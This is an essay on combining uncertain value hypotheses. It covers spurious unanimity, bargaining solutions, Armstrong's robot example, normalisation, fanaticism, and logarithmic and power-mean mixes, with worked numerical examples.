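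Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects to treating agreements like this as binding on society. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin argues that the principle goes wrong when people share a preference for different reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues would apply the principle only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its probabilities a weighted sum of theirs. The unrestricted principle conflicts with combining utilities and beliefs this way. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces impossibility theorems about groups with imprecise beliefs to spurious unanimity as well.

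Spurious unanimity can also prevent a good trade. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each think their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then expects the two donations together to have the same effect as $500 for their own side. In Ord's calculation, they will switch to Oxfam only if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign. If it does a fifth as much, $2,000 for Oxfam is equivalent to $400 for their own campaign, and both will keep funding their campaigns. But at most one of them can be right about which campaign is more effective. If the campaigns are in fact equally effective, the donations cancel out, and both would be better off giving to Oxfam.

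An agent with several value hypotheses has one set of factual beliefs, and it should use the same probabilities for every hypothesis. Differences in belief then can't create a compromise. The agent may mistakenly use different probabilities if a hypothesis includes factual claims, as when a religion teaches both that damnation is the worst of evils and that a certain ritual prevents it. The agent can avoid this mistake by using the hypothesis to judge how bad damnation would be and its own evidence to judge how likely the ritual is to prevent it.

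### The small-worlds problem

Jenny's compromise is available only if she considers her two choices together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a problem for the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for what bargainers would agree on. The formula selects the compromise at (9, 9) when applied to the joint choice, but a fair coin toss for each choice when applied to them separately. The two tosses have an expected utility of 0 on each hypothesis and a one-in-four chance of the outcome at (−9, −9), in which she kills one person and supports homeless people.

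Nobody can treat a whole lifetime as a single choice, so a usable method has to work on smaller problems. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that it should give the same answer across many ways of dividing up a situation, since no single way is privileged. The weighted sum does this if the hypotheses agree that the issues are separate. With the numbers in the table and equal credences, it favours letting the two die and funding the work on extinction risk, whether Jenny makes the choices together or separately. This requires the same exchange rate throughout. If she rescaled the hypotheses for each choice so that both assigned it equal stakes, both choices would be ties.

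Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a principled way to group choices. They argue that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now, a view they call decisionism. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should compare all four and choose the compromise. She can't decide now on everything she will do for the rest of her life, so she doesn't have to compare plans for her whole life. They leave open what it takes to be able to decide on a plan, and describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic".

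Decisionism gives the right answer if Jenny makes both choices at once, but it may not if she makes them in sequence. Suppose she decides on the compromise, lets the two people die today and is due to make the donation tomorrow. By then, only the choice between the two donations remains, and her hypotheses are strictly antagonistic over it. If she applies the bargaining method again at that point, it no longer favours the work on extinction risk, although that was total utilitarianism's half of the deal. Two people who trade can guard against this, as Ord suggests, by putting money in escrow and forfeiting it if they break the agreement. Jenny has only her own resolve, so decisionism needs a further rule that she should keep to plans she has already made.

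It is also unclear how far ahead the relevant plans reach. A person can't choose every future act now, but can adopt a short rule, such as settling each issue in favour of the hypothesis on which it is unusually important. That rule would cover thousands of choices nobody has yet foreseen. If rules count as plans, the joint problem is much larger than Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest, and if they don't, decisionists need to explain why. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to the best version of the weighted sum, partly because of small worlds, but in the published version of 2024 they treat the comparison as an open question.

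### Local and global opposition

Jenny's hypotheses are opposed locally, over the options in each separate choice, so adding another issue can make a compromise possible. Opposition is global if the hypotheses are strictly antagonistic over every possible outcome. Every issue then has the same share of the stakes on both hypotheses, so combining issues only gives more points on the same downward-sloping line, where any gain on one hypothesis is a loss on the other.

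The other sources of gain fail too, even diminishing returns. If half the money does 70% of the good on one hypothesis, it also does 70% of the harm on the other.

Moral theories that look like opposites are usually not strictly antagonistic. Total utilitarianism assigns an outcome the utility H − S, where H is total happiness and S is total suffering, measured on the same scale. Negative utilitarianism assigns it −S. Both favour reducing suffering, and they conflict only over changes that raise both happiness and suffering, or lower both, and that affect happiness more.

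Suppose an agent can create up to 100 lives, each containing 3 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and can decide only how many. Creating n lives has utility 2n under total utilitarianism and −n under negative utilitarianism, so the two are strictly antagonistic. The best choice is 100 lives under total utilitarianism, with utilities (200, −100), and no lives under negative utilitarianism, with utilities (0, 0).

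Now suppose the agent could instead create 60 lives and use the remaining resources to protect them, so that each contains 3 units of happiness and only 0.2 of suffering. The total is 180 units of happiness and 12 of suffering, which gives (168, −12). This is better on both hypotheses than any lottery with between a 12% and an 84% chance of the 100 unprotected lives. In this example, any option that total utilitarianism ranks below its top option is a compromise if it contains more than 3 units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

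The theories would be strictly antagonistic over all options only if every extra unit of suffering came with the same amount of extra happiness, and that amount was more than one unit. This could be true of a narrow choice about population size, but not of every choice that includes medicine, anaesthetics or better living conditions. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests several future scenarios in which people who want to reduce suffering would gain by trading with others instead of fighting for complete control.

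### Sharing a large future

In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask which moral views could share a future in which people control the resources of many galaxies. The essay is about groups of people, but much of it also applies to a single agent's value hypotheses. They expect the largest gains where one view is easy to satisfy. For example, if people with common-sense values settled the Milky Way and total utilitarians had all the other galaxies within reach, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also trade because they value different places or kinds of resources, or because they differ in their concern for the near future or their attitudes to risk.

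Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, someone who values only bliss and someone who values mainly wisdom might agree to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, even if each would find the other's ideal world mostly worthless.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful about compromise between views that treat value as proportional to resources and count distant times and places as much as near ones. Suppose each of two such views has its own best use for a galaxy, worth 1 to that view and almost nothing to the other. Dividing the galaxies between them is then no better for either view than a lottery in which the winner gets every galaxy. A compromise would require a hybrid use of a galaxy whose value to one view plus its value to the other is more than 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill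 doubt that such a use would exist if both ideals were highly specific.

Similar values don't necessarily make compromise easier. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both think worship is what matters but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Claudia probably has more to gain from trading with either of them than they have from trading with each other, since nobody can give the same act of worship to two gods.

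Moral views that agree today may also disagree in the distant future. Hedonists and people who think that what matters is satisfying our desires can agree on curing diseases and ending extreme poverty. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the two groups to diverge as technology allows each group to pursue its own ideal more exactly, since a life of maximal pleasure might contain hardly any desires.

The prospects for compromise between total and negative utilitarianism may be better than this general argument suggests. Both value outcomes in proportion to the amounts of happiness and suffering, but a galaxy used to satisfy one isn't necessarily lost to the other. If advanced technology could create happiness with almost no suffering, the best future under total utilitarianism would be nearly as good, by negative utilitarian standards, as an empty one.

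Threats could destroy these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, adds that groups might modify themselves or make binding commitments so that they would in fact produce things others regard as bad. Even a few executed threats could be disastrous on a view that gives bad things much more weight than good ones. If 1% of all resources went to carrying out threats and each unit of harm counted a hundred times as much as a unit of good, the harm would outweigh all the good the other 99% could do.

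If a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a future that achieves most of the possible value is likely only on a narrow range of views. On these views, value has an upper limit, goods can offset harms, and harms don't weigh much more heavily than goods. If threats can be prevented, they expect trade to fall short only on views that value resources without limit. These are informal judgements, and they acknowledge they have not studied threats in depth.

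Value hypotheses held by a single agent can't threaten each other in this way, because the agent controls all the resources. The problem would arise only if the agent settled its uncertainty by imagining the hypotheses as bargainers who could commit to harming one another.

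## What does a credence-weighted sum do with opposed hypotheses?

The most popular way of combining value hypotheses is a weighted sum. The agent multiplies an option's utility on each hypothesis by its credence in that hypothesis, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. With credences p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and utility functions u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, it maximises

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

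Ethicists call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it.

The main argument for the sum is an analogy with factual uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues argue that an agent should treat doubts about values the way Jill, the doctor with three drugs, should treat her doubt about which drug kills. People are unsure about biology, history and mathematics, and nobody thinks each subject needs its own decision rule. Moral truths may be necessary truths, but it still makes sense to speak of the chance that utilitarianism is right. The thousandth decimal digit of π is also necessary, and someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7.

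They also imagine a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons, and she can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If factual and moral doubts called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat the chicken.

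The analogy is weaker when the hypotheses have no common scale. Jill values cures and deaths with the same utility function whichever drug is dangerous, but an agent unsure whether total utilitarianism or anti-natalism is correct has two utility functions. MacAskill and colleagues make this argument only for theories with comparable units and defend the sum on other grounds when the units aren't comparable.

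A credence-weighted sum avoids the problem that led Gustafsson to abandon My Favourite Theory. In his example, the option worth 4 under both hypotheses has the higher total, so the agent chooses it however its credences shift.

### Cancellation

Suppose an agent has credence p in a hypothesis with utility function u and credence 1 − p in its exact negative. The weighted sum is

pu + (1 − p)(−u) = (2p − 1)u.

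If p is more than one half, the sum ranks the options exactly as u does. If p is less than one half, it ranks them in the opposite order. If p is exactly one half, every option scores 0 and the sum gives no guidance. An agent with 51% credence in u maximises 0.02u, so it makes the same choices as an agent certain of u. It therefore chooses the option that is worst by the standard of the opposed hypothesis, even though it has 49% credence in that hypothesis.

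The tipping point is one half only because the two functions are on the same scale. If the opposed hypothesis has the utility function −ku + c, the sum is (p − (1 − p)k)u plus a constant, and the tipping point is k/(1 + k). With k = 10, the agent follows u only if its credence in u is above about 91%.

In Procreation, let p be Jane's credence in total utilitarianism. The sum gives fertility 20p − 10, contraception 10 − 20p and the malaria nets 3. Jane therefore gives everything to contraception if p is below 0.35, to the nets if p is between 0.35 and 0.65, and to fertility if p is above 0.65. Raising p from 0.64 to 0.66 moves her from an option worth 3 on both hypotheses to one worth 10 on total utilitarianism and −10 on anti-natalism. If we multiply the anti-natalist values by ten, she chooses the nets only if p is between about 0.84 and 0.95.

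A compromise option can exist without having the highest credence-weighted sum. When no compromise option exists, the option with the highest sum is always the one that one of the hypotheses ranks highest, apart from ties. This is because no option then lies above the line between the two top-ranked options, and a weighted average of utilities along a line is highest at one of its ends.

### The robot between two squares

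Armstrong's robot example, which concerns Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises it), shows how the sum behaves as the options change. The robot has 50.1% credence in a reward function that favours the left square and 49.9% in one that favours the right, and it can't learn any more about which is correct. Maximising the sum sends the robot to the left square, where it stays forever, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points makes the other reward function irrelevant.

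The table shows what the robot does in each version of the example, and what it would do if the two credences were swapped. Each pair gives the reward per turn on the left function, then the right function.

| Best squares available | Choice at 50.1% credence in the left function | Choice at 49.9% |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7) as well | (0.7, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.7) |
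| (1.5, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1.5) as well | (1.5, −0.1) | (−0.1, 1.5) |

In the second row, the compromise at (0.7, 0.5) has a weighted total of 0.6002 per turn, compared with 0.501 for the left square. A robot that maximised only the more likely reward function would go to the left square. With the weighted sum, the robot chooses one of the two compromises as long as its credence in the left function is between 37.5% and 62.5%. In the third row, the robot gets 0.7016 per turn by its own estimate, but the downsides include a small loss on the right function.

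If the two rewards were exact negatives, worth 1 and −1 in the left square and −1 and 1 in the right, the total for the left square would be only 0.002 per turn, but the robot would still stay there forever.

In another version, the rewards diminish very slowly. After n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) on the corresponding function. The robot also discounts later turns, so that it has a best policy. Armstrong reports that this policy returns to both squares infinitely often for any nonzero credences. Suppose the robot has 90% credence in the left function. A first turn on the right then has a weighted value of 0.1, and after about 3,000 turns on the left, another turn there has a lower weighted value than that.

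Armstrong thinks this explains much of people's fear of Goodhart's law. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both, so a sum of linear rewards leaves out the diminishing returns we know our values have. But diminishing returns help only if the hypotheses value different things. If the hypotheses are u and −u, with credence p in u, the sum is (2p − 1)u whatever the shape of u, and the robot never changes sides.

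### Agreement in advance

Armstrong argues that the robot's one-sided choice is fairer than it looks. Imagine someone who cares only about the right square and must approve a plan for the robot before learning the credences, when each reward function is equally likely to turn out to be the more probable one. If the robot follows the more probable function, it has an even chance of spending every turn in the right square, for an expected value of 0.5 per turn. If it keeps walking between the squares, it loses turns to crossing. With one turn in each square and one turn crossing each way, it would be in the right square only a quarter of the time. The same reasoning applies to someone who cares only about the left square, so both would approve the plan in advance, although one of them would regret it later.

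Armstrong points out that following the less probable function, or one picked at random, is also worth 0.5 per turn to each of them. The argument therefore supports committing to one function, but not specifically the one with more credence. The case for choosing the more probable function depends on the credences being accurate. If functions with 50.1% credence are correct 50.1% of the time, a robot that follows the more probable function will serve the correct one slightly more often than not.

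In the version with 1.5 and −0.1, each party expects (1.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.7 per turn from the plan, so both would accept the risk of a small loss. With exact negatives, each expects (1 − 1)/2 = 0, the same as from leaving the robot in the middle, so neither has a reason to approve the plan or to object to it.

The argument can fail if some outcomes are very bad. Armstrong warns that flat or inward-curving frontiers matter most if the future could contain fates worse than extinction. Suppose we replace −0.1 with −100, and the robot will have 99.9% credence in one function and 0.1% in the other. The square worth 1.5 and −100 then has a weighted total of about 1.4, compared with 0.999 for the plain square, so a robot that maximises the sum chooses it. But if the parties don't know which function will be favoured, each has an even chance of 1.5 or −100, an average of about −49, so neither would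 approve the plan.

An agent with accurate credences could reply that the function that loses 100 has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct. This is a good reply, but the defense of the sum now relies on the credences being accurate, and no longer on an agreement made without knowing them.

Credences could also be biased against the correct hypothesis. Armstrong considers this typical of the cases that worry people about AI, because the candidate reward functions are often simple proxies, the ideal function is complicated, and many learning methods penalise complexity. Suppose the correct function is the more probable of the two only 10% of the time. In the basic example, following the more probable function is then worth 0.1 per turn on average, as measured by the correct function, while picking at random is worth 0.5. If the functions are exact negatives of each other, following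 the more probable one is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 per turn, and picking at random is worth 0.

Armstrong would ideally correct the bias by giving the right function more credence, and would otherwise force the system to treat the candidates more evenly. If the right function isn't among the candidates, no choice of weights can add it.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, added in a comment that the example assumes the robot can't learn which function is correct. If it can, acting on the current sum is almost always worse than gathering information first.

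### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known theorem in favour of weighted sums in 1955. It concerns a society of individuals, but it also applies to an agent with several value hypotheses. Suppose the agent's overall preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility, and so does the ranking of lotteries under each hypothesis. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries if they are equally good under every hypothesis, and that it prefers a lottery that is better under some hypotheses and worse under none. Then the agent's overall utility function is a weighted sum of the hypotheses' utility functions.

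Lotteries with the same list of utilities (u₁, …, uₙ) must have the same overall utility, so overall utility depends only on that list. An even lottery between two options has an overall utility halfway between theirs, and each utility in its list is also halfway between the corresponding utilities of the two options. The only functions of the list that behave this way for all lotteries are weighted sums, possibly with a constant added. Since the agent never goes against a unanimous preference, it doesn't need negative weights.

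These conditions don't determine the size of the weights. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) describes a version that adds anonymity, the condition that it makes no difference who gets which level of welfare. The result is a plain sum in which everyone counts equally. This version assumes that we can compare one person's welfare with another's. The paper uses a single ranking for all individuals to make these comparisons, and shows that the core of the result holds without any of the expected utility axioms. Value hypotheses have no such shared ranking, so the agent can't use anonymity to fix the weights.

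For a strictly antagonistic pair, the theorem is even less informative. Any lottery that is better than another on one hypothesis is worse on the other, so there are no unanimous preferences to respect. If the utility functions are u and −u and the weights are a and b, the sum is (a − b)u. The agent satisfies Harsanyi's conditions whether it follows u, follows −u or is indifferent between all lotteries.

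### Every frontier option maximises some sum

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the agent obeys the expected utility axioms. *A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post, presents a related result without that assumption. Suppose an agent cares about several things, such as its own welfare, its family's welfare and the survival of civilisation, and can choose a policy for the rest of its life. Suppose also that the set of policies is convex, meaning that the agent can randomise between any two of them. Then every policy on the Pareto frontier maximises a weighted sum of the agent's values, with non-negative weights.

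On a graph with one value on each axis, the available policies fill a region with no dents. At any point on the region's Pareto frontier, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the weights of a sum that the point maximises. So if an agent's policy maximises no weighted sum, another available policy is better on at least one value and worse on none.

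The result doesn't determine which point on the frontier to choose. In Procreation, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 select fertility, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 select the nets, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 select contraception. Each weight combines a credence with an exchange rate. Doubling the units of a hypothesis has the same effect as doubling its credence relative to the others, so we can't infer the agent's credences from the weights behind a choice.

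Some commenters on the post dispute that the theorem gives anyone a reason to adopt a weighted sum. An agent could use a bargaining formula that always picks an option on the frontier. Each choice would then maximise some weighted sum, but the weights could differ for every set of options. One commenter describes a case where the sum adds nothing, in which someone works out the bargaining solution, derives the weights that yield it, and programs an AI system with those weights so that it can find the same solution again. The reply is that an agent with probabilities for the choices it will face can compare whole procedures in advance, and a procedure on the frontier in this wider sense maximises a sum with fixed weights.

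### Straight frontiers

On a straight frontier, the points between the ends maximise the weighted sum at only one ratio of weights, and at that ratio every point on the frontier ties. In Torn Up, an agent that weights the two theories equally is indifferent between all divisions of the fortune, so it may split the fortune evenly but does not prefer to. At any other weights, it gives everything to deworming or everything to soup kitchens.

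Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are likewise inclined to accept that, if the returns to both causes are constant, splitting James's budget between poverty and animal welfare is no better than giving it all to one of them.

Straight frontiers also make the choice sensitive to small errors in the credences. Armstrong explains that such an error can move the choice from one end of a straight frontier to the other, whereas on a rounded frontier it moves the choice only a short distance. Without the nets, Jane would give all her savings to fertility at 50.1% credence in total utilitarianism and all of them to contraception at 49.9%.

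On whichever theory is right, the wrong choice loses 20 points, the whole distance from best to worst. A defender of the sum can answer that such a mistake loses only 0.04 in expectation, since at 50.1% fertility has a total of 0.02 and contraception −0.02. But the expected loss is small only because the sum has already cancelled the two theories against each other.

### Normalisation

All these totals depend on an exchange rate between the hypotheses. MacAskill and colleagues show that an agent can't get a single rate from what utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree about. Suppose a drug would give each of two people of the same age nine more years, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. Both theories agree that saving both people is twice as good as saving one. If the people are 16, saving one is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism,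 so equating the two values makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian ones. If they are 64, saving one is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but only about 0.54 on prioritarianism, so the rate becomes about 16.5.

Normalisation sets the exchange rate between theories using a statistical feature of their utility functions. Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the range, so that the best option has the same value on every theory and so does the worst. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to give every theory equal influence for a given credence. They formalise equal influence in two ways, and both require equal variance. The first measures how far a theory is from valuing all options equally, and the second measures how much a theory gains from a small increase in its credence.

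They object that equalising ranges favours theories that sort options into two classes. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is as wrong as anything can be, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. If the ranges are equal, a lie on the absolutist theory is as bad as 10 billion lives of agony on utilitarianism. The agent then shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save its family, even if its credence in absolutism falls to one in a hundred million. Equalising variance instead of range shrinks the absolutist scale, because so many of that theory's options are at the extremes.

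Both methods treat exact opposites evenly, since a function and its negative have the same range and the same variance. Some other methods, such as equalising the distance from the mean to the maximum, don't. Suppose four options are worth 0, 0, 0 and 4 on one hypothesis and 0, 0, 0 and −4 on its negative. This method divides the first function by 3 and the second by 1. The first hypothesis then needs more than 75% credence to prevail, just because its good option is rare.

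Range and variance normalisation give the same answer in Procreation. Both theories assign the scores 10, 3 and −10, so either method restores the original table even if someone has multiplied a column by ten. On any straight frontier between two favourites, both methods scale the scores so that one hypothesis gains exactly what the other loses as we move along it. The normalised sum then picks the favourite of the hypothesis with more credence, as My Favourite Theory does.

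Normalisation causes a problem for choices between two options, where any disagreement is strict antagonism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism. The person likes meat only slightly more than vegetarian food. If we normalise over just these two options, the slight preference for meat counts as much as the moral objection to it, so the person should eat the meat because 60% is the higher credence. To preserve the difference in stakes, we have to normalise over a wider range of possible choices.

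Normalisation can also be sensitive to options that nobody would choose. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grantmaker named Abdullah is unsure whether animals have moral status.

| Proposal | Animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects both humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
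| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and only the first three proposals, both range and variance normalisation favour eradicating the disease. If someone submits the migraine proposal, both favour cash instead. The new proposal stretches the scale of the theory on which animals count, so normalisation shrinks that theory's differences between the other three. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest normalising only over options on the Pareto frontier, which would prevent this. That restriction wouldn't make range and variance normalisation agree in general. Variance normalisation also depends on how the agent counts its options, such as whether flicking a switch left and flicking it right are one option or two.

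### Fanaticism

A weighted sum is fanatical when a theory with extremely low credence determines the decision because the stakes are enormous under that theory. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that this can happen gradually. As more lives are at stake, the sum increasingly favours the option ranked highest under total utilitarianism and similar views, even if the agent has little credence in them. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in a theory on which a policy gains one unit per life, and 99% in a theory on which it loses 10 units however many lives it affects. The policy's weighted sum is positive once it affects more than 990 lives.

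Infinite stakes make the problem worse. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which gives lying a value of 9.99, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The credence-weighted sum for lying is therefore infinitely negative, so Doug should not lie by this rule, and the same holds for any credence in absolutism above zero.

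But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options now have an expected value of minus infinity. In general, an agent has some credence that any given option is infinitely right and some that it is infinitely wrong, so the option's expected value is undefined. Even at equal credences, the infinities don't cancel as finite utilities that are exact negatives would. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that this "simply breaks" the rule.

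The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested either accepting the fanatical conclusion or giving such theories zero or infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both responses. Zero credence would mean that no evidence could ever change the agent's mind, and accepting the conclusion doesn't help if the sum is undefined. They argue that factual uncertainty raises the same problem, for example about an infinitely good heaven, and expect the best solution there to work for moral uncertainty too. This preserves the analogy between the two kinds of uncertainty but doesn't give the agent a usable rule.

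They also suggest that absolutism might rank options without implying how much worse one is than another. Alternatively, Doug could set the exchange rate by treating a lie as equally bad on both theories, which makes saving ten lives infinitely important on utilitarianism. If he is unsure which rate is right, he should lie as long as he has at least 1/99 as much credence in this version of utilitarianism as in absolutism. This gives the intuitive answer because it weighs one infinite stake against another. Utilitarianism at the ordinary exchange rate then matters only as a tie-breaker, however much credence Doug has in it.

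### Credences that vary by option

If option A has a higher utility than option B on every hypothesis, A also has a higher weighted sum, as long as the weights are fixed and positive. This is no longer guaranteed if the weights differ between options.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a system should adjust its moral credences to its situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country can save either a store of insulin in one room or an unconscious patient in another. The robot doesn't have enough computing power to work out the consequences of saving the insulin, so they reduce its credence in any theory that relies on such calculations. They make this reduction separately for each action.

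The robot starts with 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and 40% in two-level utilitarianism, which scores them 4 and 3. Two-level utilitarianism follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. For the left room, both theories depend on unreliable calculations, so the credences stay the same. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism has a reliable rule about saving lives, so its credence rises to 87% and that of act utilitarianism falls to 13%. The left room totals 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the right room totals about 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot goes right even though both theories favour the left room.

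This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the robot to prefer one option to another whenever every theory ranks it higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation can occur under a broad class of combination rules and ways of adjusting credences. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within subgroups reverses when the subgroups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil take the violation to show that a rule which ignores context leaves out something important, and they don't regard it as a flaw.

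But the robot's choice depends on where each theory's zero is. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, they become 1 and 0, and its ranking of lotteries stays the same. The left room now totals 1 and the right room 0, so the robot goes left. If the credences were the same for every option, moving a zero would shift every total equally and leave the choice unchanged. An agent that doubts its predictions can avoid the problem by lowering its confidence in the predicted consequences rather than its credence in the theories.

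## What do logarithmic and other concave mixes change?

A weighted sum counts each extra unit of utility under a hypothesis the same, however much there already is. On a straight frontier, an agent maximizing that sum therefore goes all the way to one end. In a concave mix, each extra unit counts for less the more there already is under that hypothesis, so the agent has a reason to choose a point in between.

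The best-known concave mixes belong to one family. Choose a zero point for each hypothesis, and let gᵢ be an option's gain on hypothesis i, which is its expected utility minus that zero. If the credences p₁, …, pₙ add up to 1, the power mean with exponent r is

(p₁g₁ʳ + p₂g₂ʳ + … + pₙgₙʳ)^(1/r).

When the exponent r is 1, the power mean is the weighted sum. As r falls, the smaller gains matter more. As r approaches 0, the power mean approaches the product g₁^p₁ × g₂^p₂ × … × gₙ^pₙ. As r approaches minus infinity, it approaches the smallest gain, whatever the credences are.

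The logarithm of the product is

p₁ log g₁ + p₂ log g₂ + … + pₙ log gₙ.

Suppose an agent raises an option's gain under each hypothesis to the power of its credence in that hypothesis, then multiplies the results. The log mix ranks options in the same order as this product, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use this fact to interpret the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the same product. An agent can therefore arrive at Nash's formula without imagining any bargainers. Splitting a hypothesis into equivalent versions also leaves the ranking unchanged. If a hypothesis with 60% credence and gain g is split into two with 30% each, the product stays the same, because g^0.3 × g^0.3 = g^0.6.

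In Procreation, suppose Jane has 80% credence in total utilitarianism and 20% in anti-natalism. We measure gains from the worst available outcome, which is −10 on each theory. If she gives a share m of her savings to malaria nets and spends the rest on fertility, the gain is 20 − 7m on total utilitarianism and 13m on anti-natalism. The log mix is 0.8 log(20 − 7m) + 0.2 log(13m), which is highest at m = 4/7. She therefore gives about 57% to the nets under the log mix, but nothing under the weighted sum.

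| Exponent | Share for nets | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 0% | 10 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 7.9 | −6.1 |
| 0 (log mix) | 57% | 6 | −2.6 |
| −1 | 77% | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 100% | 3 | 3 |

The log mix also responds more smoothly to Jane's credences. Like the weighted sum, it gives all the money to the nets if her credence in total utilitarianism is between 35% and 65%. Above 65%, it shifts money to fertility gradually instead of all at once, and the nets still get some money unless she is certain of total utilitarianism.

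The exponent often makes no difference. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on strategic games, compares three ways of scoring an outcome: the sum of the players' payoffs, the smaller payoff, and the product of their gains over each player's lowest payoff. The three largely agree. An exception is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The sum often gives the same score whether both drivers swerve or only one does, while the other two measures score it higher when both swerve.

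### Zeros and units

Each power mean requires the agent to know different things about the hypotheses' scales. To use the weighted sum, the agent needs an exchange rate between units, but the choice of zeros doesn't matter. The log mix requires a zero for each hypothesis. It requires no exchange rate because log(10g) = log 10 + log g, so multiplying a hypothesis's scores by ten adds the same amount to every option's total and leaves the choice unchanged. The minimum requires both zeros and an exchange rate, because the agent has to determine which hypothesis gives an option the lowest score.

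The next table shows what this means for Jane at 80% credence in total utilitarianism.

| Change to the anti-natalist scale | Weighted sum | Log mix | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All to fertility | 57% to nets | 100% to nets |
| All scores and the zero multiplied by ten | All to contraception | 57% to nets | 15% to nets |
| Zero moved from −10 to −20 | All to fertility | All to fertility | 50% to nets |

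In the last two columns, the rest of the money goes to fertility. The log mix doesn't need the missing exchange rate, but it depends on a zero point that the theories don't supply either. Choosing this zero point is the same problem as choosing the default point in bargaining.

A log mix can use the worst available outcome as its zero only if a worst outcome exists. On total utilitarianism, adding more suffering always makes an outcome worse, so utility has no lower limit. If the agent's options include arbitrarily bad outcomes, there is no worst one to use as the zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this problem by assuming that the available utilities are bounded.

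Even when a worst outcome exists, it may be so bad that the log mix is no longer cautious. If Jane could also cause the disaster that scores −100 on both theories, the zero would move to −100, and the gains from her real options would lie between 90 and 110. A logarithm is almost a straight line over such a short range, so the log mix would give everything to fertility, as the weighted sum does.

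In a log mix, any hypothesis with positive credence can rule out an option whose gain under that hypothesis is zero. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so if the agent has to choose between gains of (1,000, 0) and (1, 1) and can't mix them, the log mix selects (1, 1) even if the agent has 99.9% credence in the first hypothesis. An unlikely hypothesis can have this effect even though multiplying its scores can't make it dominate the mix.

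The soft minimum is a different rule that also uses a logarithm. One common version, known as log-sum-exp, is

−(1/α) log(p₁e^(−αu₁) + … + pₙe^(−αuₙ)).

The log mix adds logarithms, while this formula takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The rule is close to the weighted sum when α is close to 0 and close to the minimum when α is very large. The formula works with negative utilities of any size, so it doesn't need a worst outcome. But it does need a common scale, because changing the zero or unit of one hypothesis's utilities can change the choice.

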